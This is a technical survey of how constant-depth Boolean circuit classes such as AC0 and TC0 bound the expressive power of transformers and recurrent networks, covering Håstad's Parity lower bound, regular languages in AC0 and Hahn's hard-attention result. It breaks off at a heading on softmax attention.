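# What constant-depth circuits (AC0) show about what recurrent networks and transformers can compute

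## Background: circuits, transformers and recurrent networks

AC0 is the class of computational problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using only AND, OR and NOT gates. Complexity theorists have studied it since the early 1980s, largely because it is one of the few classes for which they can prove that a given problem lies outside. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it to measure what transformers and recurrent networks (RNNs) can compute. Both are neural networks that process sequences. Transformers underlie almost every large language model, while RNNs are an older design that has returned in a simplified, linear form.

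Transformers and RNNs differ in how many steps they perform one after another. Both take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer takes all the tokens at once and passes them through a fixed number of layers, so a model with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of computation whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. An RNN takes one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each, so its number of steps grows with the length of the text. One might guess that an RNN can therefore compute things a transformer cannot. Making this guess precise requires a measure that applies to both, such as the depth and size of a circuit. Depth counts the steps that must happen one after another, and size counts the total work.

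Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits suit transformers better than the older classification of languages by grammars and automata, because a transformer is a parallel computation of fixed depth. Automata look more like RNNs, since they pass an explicit state from one symbol to the next. But an RNN can also be unrolled into a circuit by stacking one copy of its update step per token, which makes the circuit's depth grow in proportion to the input length. The question is when a shallower circuit can compute the same function.

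### Circuits, families and uniformity

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Wires run from n input bits through the gates to a single output gate, and each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and a gate's fan-in is the number of wires that enter it. The depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, on its way to the output.

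A circuit of depth 2 can decide whether a string of n bits contains two ones in a row. Each pair of neighbouring bits feeds an AND gate, and all n − 1 results feed one OR gate. The circuit has n gates and its depth is the same for every n, but the OR gate has fan-in n − 1. If gates could take only two inputs each, a tree of OR gates would have to replace it, with depth about log₂ n, or 20 levels for a million bits. Constant-depth circuits therefore need unlimited fan-in to compute functions that depend on every bit of a long input, because with two-input gates the output can depend on only a constant number of input bits.

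A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at all lengths requires a circuit family, which is a sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … with one circuit Cₙ for each input length n. The family has "polynomial size" if Cₙ has at most about n^c gates for some fixed c, and "constant depth" if the same bound on depth holds for every circuit in the family.

This definition doesn't require the circuits in a family to be related to one another, so a family can decide a language that no algorithm can. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* illustrates this with the unary halting language, which contains the string of n ones exactly when n, written in binary, encodes a program and an input on which that program eventually halts. This language is undecidable. But each length has only one string of ones, and the right answer for it is either yes or no. If the answer is yes, let Cₙ be the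 AND of all the inputs; if it is no, let Cₙ always output 0. The resulting family has depth 1 and decides the language, though no algorithm can generate its circuits.

Uniformity excludes such families. A family is uniform if a simple algorithm, given n, can produce the description of Cₙ. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains that results about transformers use two versions of "simple". The algorithm either has logarithmic memory or is an even weaker one that runs in logarithmic time. The second has too little time to write out a circuit, so it answers single queries instead, such as whether gate 17 is an OR gate or feeds gate 40.

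### The classes from AC0 to P

Five classes, each inside the next, make up the scale:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

- AC0 holds the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 goes back to gates with at most two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n.
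- L holds the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve with about log n bits of working memory, enough for a handful of pointers into the input.
- P holds everything that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

Only the first inclusion, of AC0 in TC0, is known to be strict. AC0 circuits cannot decide whether most of their input bits are ones, or whether the number of ones is odd (parity). Fixing most of the input bits at random makes a shallow AND/OR circuit trivial, but parity still depends on every remaining bit. The inclusions above TC0 are only conjectured to be strict, and no one has ruled out that TC0 equals P. Recent machine-generated mathematics has not changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October 2026, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but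 none of its 40 headings in theoretical computer science mentions a separation between TC0, NC1, L and P.

A network that computes only AC0 functions provably cannot do some simple tasks. The corresponding claim about harder tasks for networks that compute only TC0 functions depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which nearly everyone in the field believes but no one has proved.

Real chips have gates with few inputs, so the depth of an NC1 circuit is a reasonable proxy for running time on ideal parallel hardware. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at current context lengths, from 64,000 to a million tokens, logarithmic depth is about 16 to 20 levels, while depth that grows as the square of the logarithm is about 256 to 400. The paper treats logarithmic depth as the limit of efficient parallelisation.

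### The transformer

A transformer first converts each token to a vector of d numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then performs an attention step and a feedforward step.

In the attention step, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of position j from the standpoint of position i is

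s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_key,

where d_key is the length of the key vectors. The score is high when the query and the key point in the same direction. A weighting function converts the scores s_i1, …, s_in into weights α_i1, …, α_in that sum to 1, and position i receives the weighted sum α_i1 v_1 + … + α_in v_n. The layer passes this through one more matrix and adds the result to the vector that position i already had.

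In the feedforward step, the layer applies a small network, W₂ · ReLU(W₁y + b₁) + b₂, to each position separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Attention is therefore the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, which is why most of the theory is about attention.

Real transformer layers run several attention "heads" in parallel and normalise the vectors between steps. The number of heads matters little to the theory, since one head per layer can replace several if the depth grows by a constant factor (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, 2026). But Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that normalisation can drastically change the architecture's power, depending on how one models it.

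Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets s_ij to −∞ whenever j comes after i, so that later positions get zero weight. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines either a yes-or-no answer or the next token. A text generator can append that token to its input and run again. Writing out intermediate steps this way before answering is called chain of thought, and each pass adds sequential computation. Claims about a transformer's fixed depth therefore apply only to a single pass.

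That leaves the weighting function. In practice it is softmax, which gives position j the weight

exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in)).

If the four scores are 2, 5, 5 and 1, the softmax weights are about 0.024, 0.484, 0.484 and 0.009. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) points out that the softmax weight of a visible position is never exactly 0, and is exactly 1 only if no other position is visible. The exponentials make softmax awkward to analyse, which led researchers to work with idealised versions, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025).

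Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one position with the highest score. Two of the scores above tie for highest, and the usual rule picks the leftmost, so the weights are 0, 1, 0, 0. (Some proofs pick the rightmost instead.) Average hard attention, which some papers call saturated attention, splits the weight equally among the tied positions and gives 0, ½, ½, 0. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) defines it as the limit of softmax when all the scores are divided by a "temperature" that falls to zero. It is therefore closer to real attention than unique hard attention is, and Strobl and colleagues report an argument that it approximates trained transformers realistically.

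The treatment of ties affects what hard attention computes. Suppose all n scores are equal and the value at each position is the input bit there. Average hard attention then returns the mean of the bits, which is the fraction of ones in the input, while unique hard attention returns the first bit.

### Recurrent networks

An RNN keeps a state h, a vector of fixed length, and updates it once per token:

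h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t).

Here x_t is the vector for the t-th token, and the function f is the same at every step. Merrill and colleagues let f be any finite combination of additions, multiplications, maxima, exponentials and square roots. A simple case is the ReLU RNN, where f(h, x) = max(Ah + Bx, 0) for two matrices A and B. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) allows f to be any function and limits only the number of bits in the state. An RNN this general is unrealistic but useful for impossibility proofs, because whatever it cannot compute, no real RNN with a state of the same size can compute either.

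In a linear RNN the new state is a linear function of the old one:

S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + b_t.

The state S_t may be a matrix. Both A_t and b_t can depend on the current token in complicated ways, but not on the state. For example, a state consisting of a single number can track whether the number of ones so far is odd. The state starts at S₀ = 0, and each input bit x_t gives A_t = 1 − 2x_t and b_t = x_t. A zero leaves the state unchanged, and a one replaces S with 1 − S, switching it between 0 and 1.

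When the update is linear, the final state can be written as an explicit sum. Starting from zero, S₃ = b₃ + A₃b₂ + A₃A₂b₁, and longer inputs follow the same pattern. Because matrix multiplication is associative, a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then pair up the results, and finish in about log n rounds instead of n. A nonlinear f generally allows no such shortcut. The main practical reason recurrent designs have returned is that this shortcut lets linear RNNs, including state-space models such as Mamba, train on long texts about as conveniently as transformers do. Whether linear RNNs lose computing power in exchange depends on which matrices A_t the design permits.

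### Precision and width

The number format used for this arithmetic affects what a network can compute, because a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information in its digits. Strobl and colleagues observe that results assuming real or rational numbers have made RNNs appear more powerful in theory than they are in practice. Most current work therefore limits the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Constant precision uses the same number of bits at every input length n, logarithmic precision uses a multiple of log n, and polynomial precision uses up to some power of n.

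Logarithmic precision is in effect the smallest precision at which one number can identify any position in an input of length n or hold a count up to n. Since b bits can form only 2^b different labels, telling n positions apart takes at least log₂ n bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand positions and 20 for a million. With fewer bits, at least two positions share a label, and no later computation can tell them apart by label alone. A count up to n needs about as many bits.

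A model can spread the bits that label a position over several coordinates, so a wide vector of low-precision numbers can label positions as well as a narrow vector of high-precision ones. Width is the number of coordinates in the vectors, though some papers, including Kolaitis and Sengupta's, also count the heads and the bits of precision as part of it. The obvious scheme gives each position its own coordinate and so needs width n. Bhattamishra and colleagues need only about log n dimensions, in which they find n vectors that are nearly at right angles: each has a dot product of at least 3/4 with itself and at most 1/4 with any other. A query that matches one of these vectors has a clearly larger dot product with it than with the rest, and this gap is enough for attention to pick out a position.

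Constant precision causes a different problem. To average over the whole input, attention must give each of the n positions a weight of 1/n. Suppose the number format keeps eight binary digits after the point, so that its smallest positive number is 1/256. At a thousand tokens, the correct weight is 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the average becomes zero too. Many theorists therefore prefer logarithmic precision. However, real models use formats of a fixed size, typically about 16 bits, whatever the length of the input, and neither convention is clearly right. Theorists must also make smaller choices, such as whether to round after every addition in a long sum or only at the end. Strobl and colleagues list the effect of these choices on expressive power among the open questions.

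An RNN's precision and width together determine the size of its memory. A state with m coordinates of p bits each has mp bits, so it can take at most 2^(mp) distinct values. If m and p are both constants, the RNN is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states.

### Recognising a language, and learning to

Theorists usually phrase a task as a formal language, which is a set of strings, such as all bit strings with an odd number of ones. A model recognises a language if it correctly classifies every string, of any length, as in the language or not. In Chiang's definition, the network's output at the last position is a single number that must be positive for strings in the language and negative for all others.

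Circuit theorems cover inputs of every length, even though every real model has a maximum. If the length is capped, each language becomes a finite list that a fixed circuit can store, and the distinctions between the classes disappear. Strobl and colleagues add that the practical maximum keeps growing. These are fair reasons to study all lengths, but a theorem showing that a given network must fail at some length may not show whether the failure begins at fifty tokens or fifty million.

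Some constructions let the network's weights or width depend on the input length n. They give a different network for each length, much as a circuit family gives a different circuit. This is a weaker result than a single network that works for all lengths, because training would have to find new weights every time the maximum length increased.

An architecture expresses a function if some setting of its weights computes it. An architecture cannot learn a function it cannot express, but training may fail to find the right weights for a function it can express. For example, Chiang and Cholak chose weights by hand that make a softmax transformer recognise strings with an odd number of ones. In experiments that Strobl and colleagues cite, trained transformers failed to learn the same task on strings of 2 to 50 bits. A failed training run therefore does not show that an architecture cannot express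 a function.

### The test tasks

A small set of tasks recurs throughout this literature.

| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is the number of ones odd? | `0110100`: yes, there are three |
| Majority | Are more than half of the bits ones? | `1101001`: yes, four of seven |
| Index | Which item stands at place p? | `k t r m s` with p = 4: `m` |
| Dyck, bounded depth | Do the brackets balance, with at most D open at once? | D = 2: `([])()` passes, `(([]))` fails |
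| Dyck, unbounded depth | Do the brackets balance, however deep the nesting? | `(([]))` passes, `([)]` fails |
| S5 word problem | What does a sequence of permutations do to five objects? | Swap the contents of places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2: ball 5 ends up in place 3 |

Index is in AC0. For each place i, a few gates check whether p equals i and pass on the item if it does, and a layer of OR gates collects the result. Bracket matching with bounded depth is also in AC0. With two kinds of bracket and at most three open at a time, the list of open brackets can take only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 forms, so a finite automaton can keep track of it. The language is also star-free, meaning that recognising it never requires counting modulo some number, and all star-free languages are in AC0. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that bounded nesting captures the hierarchical structure of natural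 language. Without the bound, a finite automaton cannot recognise the language, because it would have to count open brackets without limit, and the problem is in TC0 but not AC0.

Parity and Majority are both in TC0 and outside AC0, but they need different amounts of memory when the input is read one bit at a time. Parity needs a single bit of memory, which flips at each one and stays the same at each zero, so an RNN can compute it easily. Majority needs a running count, so its memory grows with log n, where n is the input length. Parity is the standard example of a task that is trivial for a step-by-step machine but impossible for AC0 circuits.

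The S5 word problem is to compute the result of a sequence of permutations of five objects. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so seven bits of memory are enough to follow a sequence of any length. Even so, the problem is complete for NC1, meaning that AC0 circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into an instance of it. A TC0 circuit family for this one task would therefore prove that TC0 and NC1 are the same class, which hardly anyone expects. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) find the same structure in a program that swaps the entries of a list and in a story in which five people trade coins. They also prove that it is present in chess when the notation gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Each permutation of five objects becomes a fixed series of moves that rearranges five pieces on the board, so any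 method that always finds the final position can solve the S5 word problem.

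## Proofs about the circuits: what AC0 can and cannot compute

AC0 circuits can compute any function of a small enough number of bits, and they can add two numbers without passing a carry digit by digit. Both facts come up repeatedly in proofs about neural networks. AC0 circuits reach their limits when the output depends on a count over the whole input.

### Lookup tables

Suppose a function f depends on only m bits. For every setting of those bits that makes f equal 1, build an AND gate that outputs 1 on that setting and on no other, by wiring in x_i where the setting has a 1 and NOT x_i where it has a 0. An OR of these gates computes f. If f is "exactly two of the three bits are ones", the formula is

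(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃).

Any function of m bits can be written as an OR of at most 2^m ANDs, since m bits have 2^m settings. When m = c·log₂ n, the bound is n^c, which is polynomial in n. This bound for functions of c·log₂ n bits is the lookup lemma.

For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. A table on 20 bits takes up to a million ANDs, and a table on 40 bits takes up to about a trillion, which is n². But a table on (log₂ n)² bits, here about 400, can take n^(log₂ n) ANDs, which grows faster than any polynomial, so the method no longer guarantees a polynomial-size circuit.

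The lemma applies to any f, including Parity, Majority and the S5 word problem on short enough inputs. In a uniform family, though, the algorithm that generates the circuit must also be able to compute the table. Simulating a model that reads only a short window of text requires little beyond this lemma.

The same counting shows that a circuit can try every possible hint of O(log n) bits. If such a hint would make a problem easy to check, the circuit can hold one copy of the checking procedure for each possible hint and take the OR of the results. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) applies this to TC0, with a written chain of thought of logarithmic length as the hint, and the resulting circuit is two layers deeper than the checking circuits.

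### Adding two numbers

Schoolbook addition looks sequential, because a carry can travel from the last digit to the first. Carry lookahead computes all the carries at once. Let a_i and b_i be the i-th bits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. Position i generates a carry if both bits are 1, and it passes on an incoming carry if at least one of them is 1:

g_i = a_i ∧ b_i,  p_i = a_i ∨ b_i.

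A carry arrives at position i exactly when some position j to its right generates one and every position in between passes it on:

c_i = OR over all j < i of (g_j ∧ p_{j+1} ∧ … ∧ p_{i−1}).

In 0111 + 0001, position 0 generates a carry and positions 1 and 2 pass it on, so c₃ = 1 and the sum is 1000. The i-th bit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of a_i, b_i and c_i are 1, so a lookup table on three bits can compute it. The circuit's depth is at most six, however long the numbers are. For two 64-bit numbers, computing the carries takes 64·65/2 = 2,080 of the long ANDs.

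A machine that adds two numbers from right to left has two states, carry and no carry. Each pair of digits sets the carry, clears it or leaves it unchanged, so the current carry depends only on the last pair that set or cleared it. Parity also needs two states, but each 1 in the input swaps them, so the current state depends on every earlier swap.

### Why Parity is outside AC0

Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that no AC0 circuit family computes Parity. Ajtai proved it independently in 1983 while studying logical formulas over finite structures. Yao then raised the lower bound on circuit size to an exponential in a power of n, and Håstad found the right power in 1986: a depth-d circuit for Parity on n bits has size at least

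exp(Ω(n^{1/(d−1)})),

where Ω hides a constant factor that may depend on d. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, traces this history and proves Håstad's bound in the proof-checking language Lean, with AI coding agents writing the Lean code under Wesonga's direction. The theorem covers non-uniform families too, so choosing a new circuit for every length does not help.

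The proof first puts the circuit in a standard form, then fixes most of the inputs at random. De Morgan's laws move every NOT down to the inputs, and merging neighbouring gates of the same kind makes the layers alternate between ANDs and ORs. The two lowest layers then consist of many formulas, each an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. The width of a formula is the largest number of inputs to any of its lowest gates.

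Next, we set most of the input bits to 0 or 1 by coin flips and leave a random few free. A wide AND usually becomes constantly false, because a single 0 is enough to make it false. If a third of the bits stay free, each input to the AND avoids becoming a 0 with probability 2/3, so an AND of 30 inputs avoids becoming constantly false with probability (2/3)³⁰, or about 5 in a million. Similarly, a wide OR usually becomes constantly true, because a single 1 is enough to make it true. After this first round, some choice of the fixed bits and their values leaves only narrow gates at the bottom of the circuit.

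Håstad's switching lemma handles the narrow formulas. Take an OR of ANDs of width w, and leave a random fraction σ of its bits free. In the version that Wesonga formalises, for σ up to 1/5, the remaining function has a decision tree of depth at most t, except with probability at most

(10σw)^t.

A decision tree reads one bit at a time, picks the next bit based on the values it has read so far, and answers after reading at most t bits. The bound doesn't depend on how many ANDs the formula contains.

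A shallow decision tree can be written as either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. Each path through the tree is an AND of at most t conditions, so the paths that end in 1 give an OR of ANDs. The paths that end in 0 similarly give an AND of ORs. A bottom formula can therefore switch to the other form, which makes its top gate the same kind as the gate above it, and the two gates merge. If all the bottom formulas switch together, the circuit loses a layer.

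All the bottom formulas can switch together if t is large enough. A circuit with S gates has at most S bottom formulas, each of width at most t. If t is about 2·log₂ S and σ is 1/(20t), each formula fails to switch with probability at most 2^(−t). These probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one way of fixing the bits makes every formula switch. For a circuit with a million gates, t is about 40 and each round leaves one bit in 800 free.

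After d − 2 such rounds, all that remains is a single formula of width at most t on about n/(3·(20t)^{d−2}) free bits. Parity, meanwhile, has only turned into the parity of the free bits or its negation. Suppose the remaining formula is an OR of ANDs, and one of its ANDs is true on some input but leaves out a free bit. Flipping that bit keeps the AND true, so the output stays 1, although the parity has changed. Every AND must therefore contain every free bit, which is impossible if there are more than t of them. (The same reasoning with 0 and 1 exchanged deals with an AND of ORs.) A circuit that does compute Parity must have

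n ≤ 3·20^{d−2}·t^{d−1},

so t, and with it log S, grows at least as fast as n^{1/(d−1)}.

### Parity of 4,096 bits

A tree of small blocks nearly matches the lower bound. For 4,096 bits, the first level computes the parity of 512 blocks of eight bits each, and each later level does the same with the previous level's results. Since 4,096 = 8⁴, four levels are enough, with 512, 64, 8 and 1 blocks.

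By the lookup lemma, each block is an OR of 128 ANDs, one for each 8-bit string with an odd number of ones. That would give two layers per level and a depth of 8. However, one can equally write a block as an AND of 128 ORs, and if the levels alternate between the two forms, adjacent layers merge and the depth falls to 5. Every block below the top must also supply the negation of its parity to the next level, which doubles its 128 gates to 256. The count, from the bottom up, is

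512·256 + 64·256 + 8·256 + 128 + 1 = 149,633 gates.

This leaves out 4,096 NOT gates at the inputs, which the usual convention does not count as a layer either. Other block sizes trade depth against size:

| Block size | Depth | Gates for Parity of 4,096 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bits | 2 | more than 10^1,200 |
| 64 bits | 3 | about 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 16 bits | 4 | 17,858,561 |
| 8 bits | 5 | 149,633 |
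| 4 bits | 7 | 21,833 |
| 2 bits | 13 | 16,379 |

A depth-5 circuit of 150,000 gates, small by the standards of modern chips, can compute the parity of every 4,096-bit string. This doesn't conflict with Håstad's theorem, which concerns how the circuit grows as the input gets longer. At depth 5, the same construction needs 32-bit blocks and about 145 trillion gates for an input of about a million bits (2²⁰). That input is 256 times longer, but the circuit is about a billion times larger. At depth 21, the construction can use two-bit blocks, and the circuit for the million-bit input needs only about 4 million gates.

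The theorem rules out no single length. Even its explicit constants give no useful information at ordinary ones. Wesonga's bound for circuits of depth 5 is

2^(k/64), where k is the fourth root of n/23,040,000,

with k and the quotients rounded down. At 4,096 bits the formula requires one gate. It first requires two gates at roughly 390 trillion bits. Wesonga makes no claim that these constants are the best possible, and the theorem applies only from some unspecified length onwards.

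The tree also extends the lookup lemma. With blocks of log₂ n bits, a circuit of depth d and polynomial size can compute the parity of about (log₂ n)^{d−1} bits. So AC0 can do some counting, as long as the number of bits to count is tiny compared with the whole input.

### Majority, multiplication and average sensitivity

AC0 cannot compute Majority either, because Parity circuits can be built from Majority circuits. A circuit can test whether at least k of n input bits are ones by appending n constant bits, of which n − k + 1 are ones, and taking the Majority of all 2n bits. For example, if two ones and two zeros are appended to four bits, more than half of the eight bits are ones exactly when at least three of the original four are. The input has exactly k ones if it has at least k but not at least k + 1, and Parity is the OR of these exact-count tests over all odd k. This takes n copies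 of the Majority circuit and a few more layers, so an AC0 family for Majority would give one for Parity, which does not exist.

Multiplication is not in AC0 either, for a similar reason, although addition is. To compute the parity of bits x₁, …, x_n by multiplication, we write them into one long number, spaced far enough apart that their sum fits into the gap between neighbours, and multiply it by a number with ones at the same spacing. The middle block of the product is x₁ + … + x_n, and the last bit of that block is the parity.

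Random restrictions also limit the average sensitivity of all AC0 functions. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of length n. For Parity it is n, since every flip changes the output. For the OR of n bits it is 2n/2^n, which is almost zero, because a flip can change the output only when the input has at most one 1. For Majority it is about 0.8·√n, or about 51 at 4,096 bits.

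A circuit of depth d and size S has average sensitivity at most of order (log S)^{d−1}. The rough idea is to fix all but a random fraction σ of the input bits at random. Each bit whose flip changes the output stays free with probability σ, so the average sensitivity shrinks by the factor σ. Let t be of order log S. By the switching lemma, some σ of order 1/t^{d−1} nearly always leaves a function that a decision tree computes by reading at most t bits, so at most t flips can change the output on any input. Dividing t by σ bounds the original average sensitivity by about t^d, and a more careful count removes one power of t. For polynomial size, the bound is a power of log n. Majority has average sensitivity of order √n, which eventually outgrows every power of log n, so this gives a second proof that Majority is outside AC0.

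Low average sensitivity also limits how often a circuit can match Parity. Flipping any bit of an input changes its parity, so if flipping a random bit of a random input leaves the circuit's output unchanged, the circuit is right on exactly one of the two inputs. A function with average sensitivity s can therefore agree with Parity on at most a fraction 1/2 + s/(2n) of the inputs. With s = 100 and n = 4,096, this is about 51 percent. On long inputs, AC0 circuits do hardly better on Parity than random guessing. Some researchers also use average sensitivity to explain which functions neural networks learn easily.

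### Which regular languages are in AC0

A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise. Some regular languages, such as Parity, lie outside AC0, but the star-free ones lie inside it. A classical theorem shows that the star-free languages are exactly those that can be defined by a first-order sentence about positions, such as "for every position x that holds an a, there is a later position y that holds a b". Such a sentence translates directly into a circuit. "For every position" becomes an AND over all n positions, "there is a position" becomes an OR, and the comparison of x with y is built into the wiring. A sentence with k nested quantifiers gives a circuit of depth proportional to k and size about n^k.

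Some regular languages that are not star-free are also in AC0. One example is the set of strings of even length. It is not star-free, since recognising it means counting modulo 2, but each circuit takes inputs of only one length and can therefore output a constant. In 1992, Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien proved exactly which regular languages are in AC0. Their theorem uses the smallest automaton for the language, whose state each string changes in some way. The language is in AC0 exactly when, for every length, the set of changes that strings of that length can produce contains no nontrivial group. A nontrivial group here is a set of two or more changes, closed under composition, that includes a change with no effect on the states involved and an inverse for every change.

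For Parity, the state changes produced by the two strings of length 1 form a group, because 0 leaves the state alone and 1 swaps the two states. For the language of even-length strings, every symbol swaps the states, so all strings of odd length swap them and all strings of even length leave them alone. No single length produces both changes, so no such group appears.

Suppose strings u and v have the same length, u leaves certain states of the automaton unchanged, and v moves those states around in a cycle. We can then replace every 0 in an input with u and every 1 with v using only wires and NOT gates, because the equal lengths mean that each input bit controls a fixed stretch of the new string. When the automaton reads the new string, it counts the ones in the original input modulo the length of the cycle. The restriction argument shows that AC0 circuits cannot do this for any modulus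 of 2 or more.

| Regular language | Star-free | In AC0 |
|---|---|---|
| No two ones in a row | yes | yes |
| Balanced brackets, nested at most D deep | yes | yes |
| Even length | no | yes |
| Odd number of ones | no | no |
| Sequences of permutations that return five objects to their places | no | no |

AC0 also contains languages that no finite automaton recognises. One example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The circuit for length 2m checks that the first m symbols are a's and the rest are b's. So neither constant depth nor constant memory implies the other.

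### Which separations have proofs

The proofs above separate AC0 from TC0 and from NC1 unconditionally, whereas TC0 ≠ NC1 and NC1 ≠ L are still conjectures. Lower bounds for TC0 are much weaker than those for AC0. They usually concern circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. These gates resemble artificial neurons. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), threshold circuits can simulate networks of smooth "sigmoid" neurons at the same depth and with polynomial overhead if the weights are polynomially bounded, and the reverse simulation adds almost no overhead.

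According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in a list of open problems, the best lower bound for computing Parity with threshold circuits of depth d is about n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires. At depth 5 this is n^1.012, barely more than one wire per input bit. Proving a lower bound of n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires for an NC1-complete function, for every constant c > 1, would show that TC0 ≠ NC1.

Even circuits with just two layers of threshold gates are hard to analyze. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, prove that such circuits need about n^2.5 gates for a certain function in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with the help of a solver for NP. Proving that TC0 does not contain all of nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time, a class that includes NP, is still listed as a goal in the problem list's entry *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier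 past ACC0∘THR*.

Razborov and Rudich explained in the 1990s why the argument for Parity does not carry over to TC0. That argument relies on a property, collapse under random restrictions, that all functions in AC0 have, that random functions lack, and that one can check quickly from a function's full table of values. Assuming standard cryptography is secure, no quick test can distinguish the TC0 functions that Naor and Reingold later built from random ones, so no argument of this kind can prove a superpolynomial lower bound for TC0.

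As of early December 2026, no published result settles whether TC0 equals NC1. *TC0 wires*, last checked on 10 August, treats the question as open. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* still called superpolynomial bounds for depth-two threshold circuits a major open problem, and a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have given those bounds.

AI systems did settle several neighbouring questions that autumn:

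- **Constant-depth circuits.** *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result that goes beyond the square-root exponent for depth-three circuits. For Parity that exponent is already exact, so the improvement must concern another function. The collection also lists a proof that Parity is outside QAC0, the quantum counterpart of AC0.
- **Logarithmic memory.** OpenAI has added a Lean version of its proof about randomness and logarithmic memory, as Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports. The theorem does not bear on whether L is larger than NC1.
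- **Algebraic circuits.** In November, Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that it does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits, since algebraic circuits could be much weaker.
- **General Boolean circuits.** Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports the first lower bound that grows faster than the input, for deciding whether all items in a list are different. That problem is itself in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs at once, so the bound separates none of the classes here.

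Specialists disagree about how soon the major separations between Boolean complexity classes might follow. Fortnow wrote on 24 November that P versus NP remains far out of reach for both people and machines. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, since both classes lie inside P.

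## Simulation proofs for transformers with hard attention

AC0 circuits can simulate any transformer in which every attention head reads exactly one position, so such a transformer cannot compute Parity or Majority, which are both outside AC0. An earlier proof of the Parity result did not construct a circuit, and it came with a weaker result for softmax attention.

### Fixing a few bits to capture attention

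*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses a technique from the circuit proof for Parity, which is to fix some of the input bits in advance and see what the rest can still influence. For example, suppose every head in a one-layer transformer gives each 1 a score of 1 and each 0 a score of 0, with ties going to the leftmost position. If the first bit is fixed to 1, every head attends to position 1 whatever the other bits are, so the answer at the last position can depend on only one free bit, the last.

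Hahn's theorem extends this to any fixed number of layers. For any small fraction, say 1 percent, if the input is long enough, fixing at most that fraction of its bits can make the output depend on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with the input length n.

The proof removes one layer at a time, from the bottom. For each first-layer head, it ranks the positions by the highest attention score each could reach. If the fixed bits make one of the top-ranked positions reach its maximum, the head will never attend to anything ranked below it. A probabilistic argument shows that one way of fixing a few bits can do this for all the first-layer heads at once. Each first-layer vector then depends on a bounded number of input bits, so the first layer can be treated as part of the input and the argument repeated for the next layer. If the vectors in one layer depend on c bits each, those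 in the next may depend on c·(2^c·kH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant. This bound grows very quickly with depth but doesn't depend on the input length n.

Parity depends on every free bit, so no such transformer computes it. Nor can one recognize balanced brackets of unbounded depth, even with one kind of bracket. To prove this, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones, then applies the theorem. The symbols in the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the transformer's output depends on only a bounded number of them. The argument doesn't rule out a language such as "all bits are ones", because a single 0 is enough to reject the string and one head can find it.

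### Softmax attention and the shrinking margin

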